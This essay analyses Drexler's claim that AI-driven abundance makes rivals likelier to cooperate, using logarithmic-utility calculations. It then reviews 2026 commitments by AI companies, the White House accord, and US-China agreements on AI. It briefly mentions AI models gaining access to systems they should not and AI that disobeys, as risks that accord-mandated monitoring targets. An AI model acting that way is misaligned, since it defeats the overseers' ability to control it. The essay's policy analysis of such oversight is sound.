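Drexler hopes that abundance will make rivals less inclined to fight, which is also a reason to think that powerful people would choose more widely shared goals. He first made the argument in a 2018 talk and developed it in an August 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If AI could multiply total resources a thousandfold, the difference between getting 50% and 90% of the new total would seem small compared with the gain from the growth itself.

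Drexler uses logarithmic utility to represent how extra resources matter less to people who already have a lot. On this measure, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose two rivals each hold 0.5 of the world's resources. If they cooperate, each ends up with 500. If one of them races for dominance, it gets 900 if it wins and 100 if it loses. With *p* as its chance of winning, racing is the better choice when

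p × ln 900 + (1 − p) × ln 100 > ln 500

This simplifies to p > ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73%. With no growth, the three amounts would be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the threshold would be the same. Multiplying every amount by a thousand adds the same number to both sides of the inequality. Under logarithmic utility, then, abundance alone gives the rivals no extra reason to cooperate.

The result changes if a failed race destroys the growth and leaves the rival with the 0.5 it started with. Racing is then the better choice only if the rival's chance of winning is above ln 1000 / ln 1800, or about 92%. The table compares this logarithmic way of valuing resources with two others. One treats every unit as equally valuable. The other has a ceiling and values an amount *Q* at Q / (Q + 1), so a very rich country has almost everything it could want.

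| How the rival values resources | No growth | Thousandfold growth | Thousandfold growth, which losing forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Logarithmically | 73% | 73% | 92% |
| With a ceiling | 63% | 90% | 99.9% |

(Each figure is the chance of winning above which racing pays.)

Drexler addresses the problem with logarithms in a footnote, where he observes that most people would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling an enormous windfall, whatever the formula implies. That amounts to choosing something like the last row, where growth does make racing less attractive even if the loser keeps a tenth of it. So his argument works only if either conflict puts the growth itself at risk or the rivals want things they can have enough of. The first is plausible for a war between nuclear powers, and the second for food, housing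 and medicine, but Drexler admits that a desire for power over others remains a problem.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that no country can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because rivals may have made secret advances and nobody knows how a conflict between AI systems would go. If that is right, hardly anyone could honestly claim a 92% chance. But leaders act on the confidence they have, and many governments have wrongly expected a short and successful war.

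The calculation also assumes that a country that cooperates can count on its rival to do the same. Suppose that racing gives an equal chance of 900 or 100 whatever the rival does, and that a country that holds back while its rival races gets 100. Countries with logarithmic utility would hold back if they trusted each other completely, since a 50% chance of 900 is below the 73% threshold. But either country would race, even without being greedy, once it thought there was more than a 32% chance that the other was racing.

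Drexler accepts this, writing that abundance "doesn't address security". He proposes combining defences strong enough to make attack pointless with inspections that reveal specific facts without giving away other secrets. Whether rivals cooperate may therefore depend more on whether each can check what the other is doing than on how much they could gain.

Even if the powerful cooperate with each other, everyone else may not benefit. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that bargaining tends to reward people in proportion to what they bring to it, and suggests this may be acceptable if everyone's resources grow enormously. With thousandfold growth, two people who started with 2 units and 1 unit would end up with 2,000 and 1,000. But a person whose only asset is her labour may bring almost nothing once AI can do her job, so even growth on that scale may leave her with very little.

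### What AI companies promised in 2026

Rival companies have the same difficulty as rival countries. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone in a close race loses ground. But it leaves Anthropic with no commitment to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

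In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to get the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies and cooperation between countries. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea of slowing down, while Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the US couldn't let China take the lead.

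The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". This access could expose dangerous behaviour earlier, but it doesn't oblige either company to train its models more slowly.

Competition law is another obstacle to coordination. It protects customers from cartels by restricting agreements between rivals, but it can also deter companies from agreeing to be careful. Amodei said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

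On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). It asks each company to do four things:

1. monitor its models during training and deployment;
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
3. bring in an independent auditor or evaluator;
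4. have independent board members oversee the reports.

The accord is not legally binding. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test. The Center for AI Safety thinks the four commitments go little further than what leading companies had already promised. It sees more potential in a passage saying that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, because that might work as the waiver Amodei wanted.

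Since then the companies have at least accepted deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The statement, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, says only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but a company that missed one would face some embarrassment and no fine.

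More laws may follow, since the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force has 120 days from early October to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the start of February.

Even with full compliance, the accord would prevent only some bad outcomes. Its controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems they shouldn't. They would help against misuse by outsiders and against AI that disobeys. But if a model faithfully carried out its owner's wishes, these controls would give an auditor no reason to object to those wishes.

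### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying they would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a speech before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

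An incident channel is useful even between countries that distrust each other. If an AI system accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick American explanation might prevent retaliation. But the agreement to talk does not require either government to build less or let the other inspect what it builds, so it does little to reduce the suspicion that drives a race.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the US had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

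China's account was less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two men were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

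If Bessent described it correctly, the military understanding is the two governments' most concrete agreement on AI. It would prohibit a machine from starting a war by itself. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as a "major" operation, and an officer who has thirty seconds to approve an AI-drafted plan has little real involvement in the decision. The rule would also still allow a person to order an attack.
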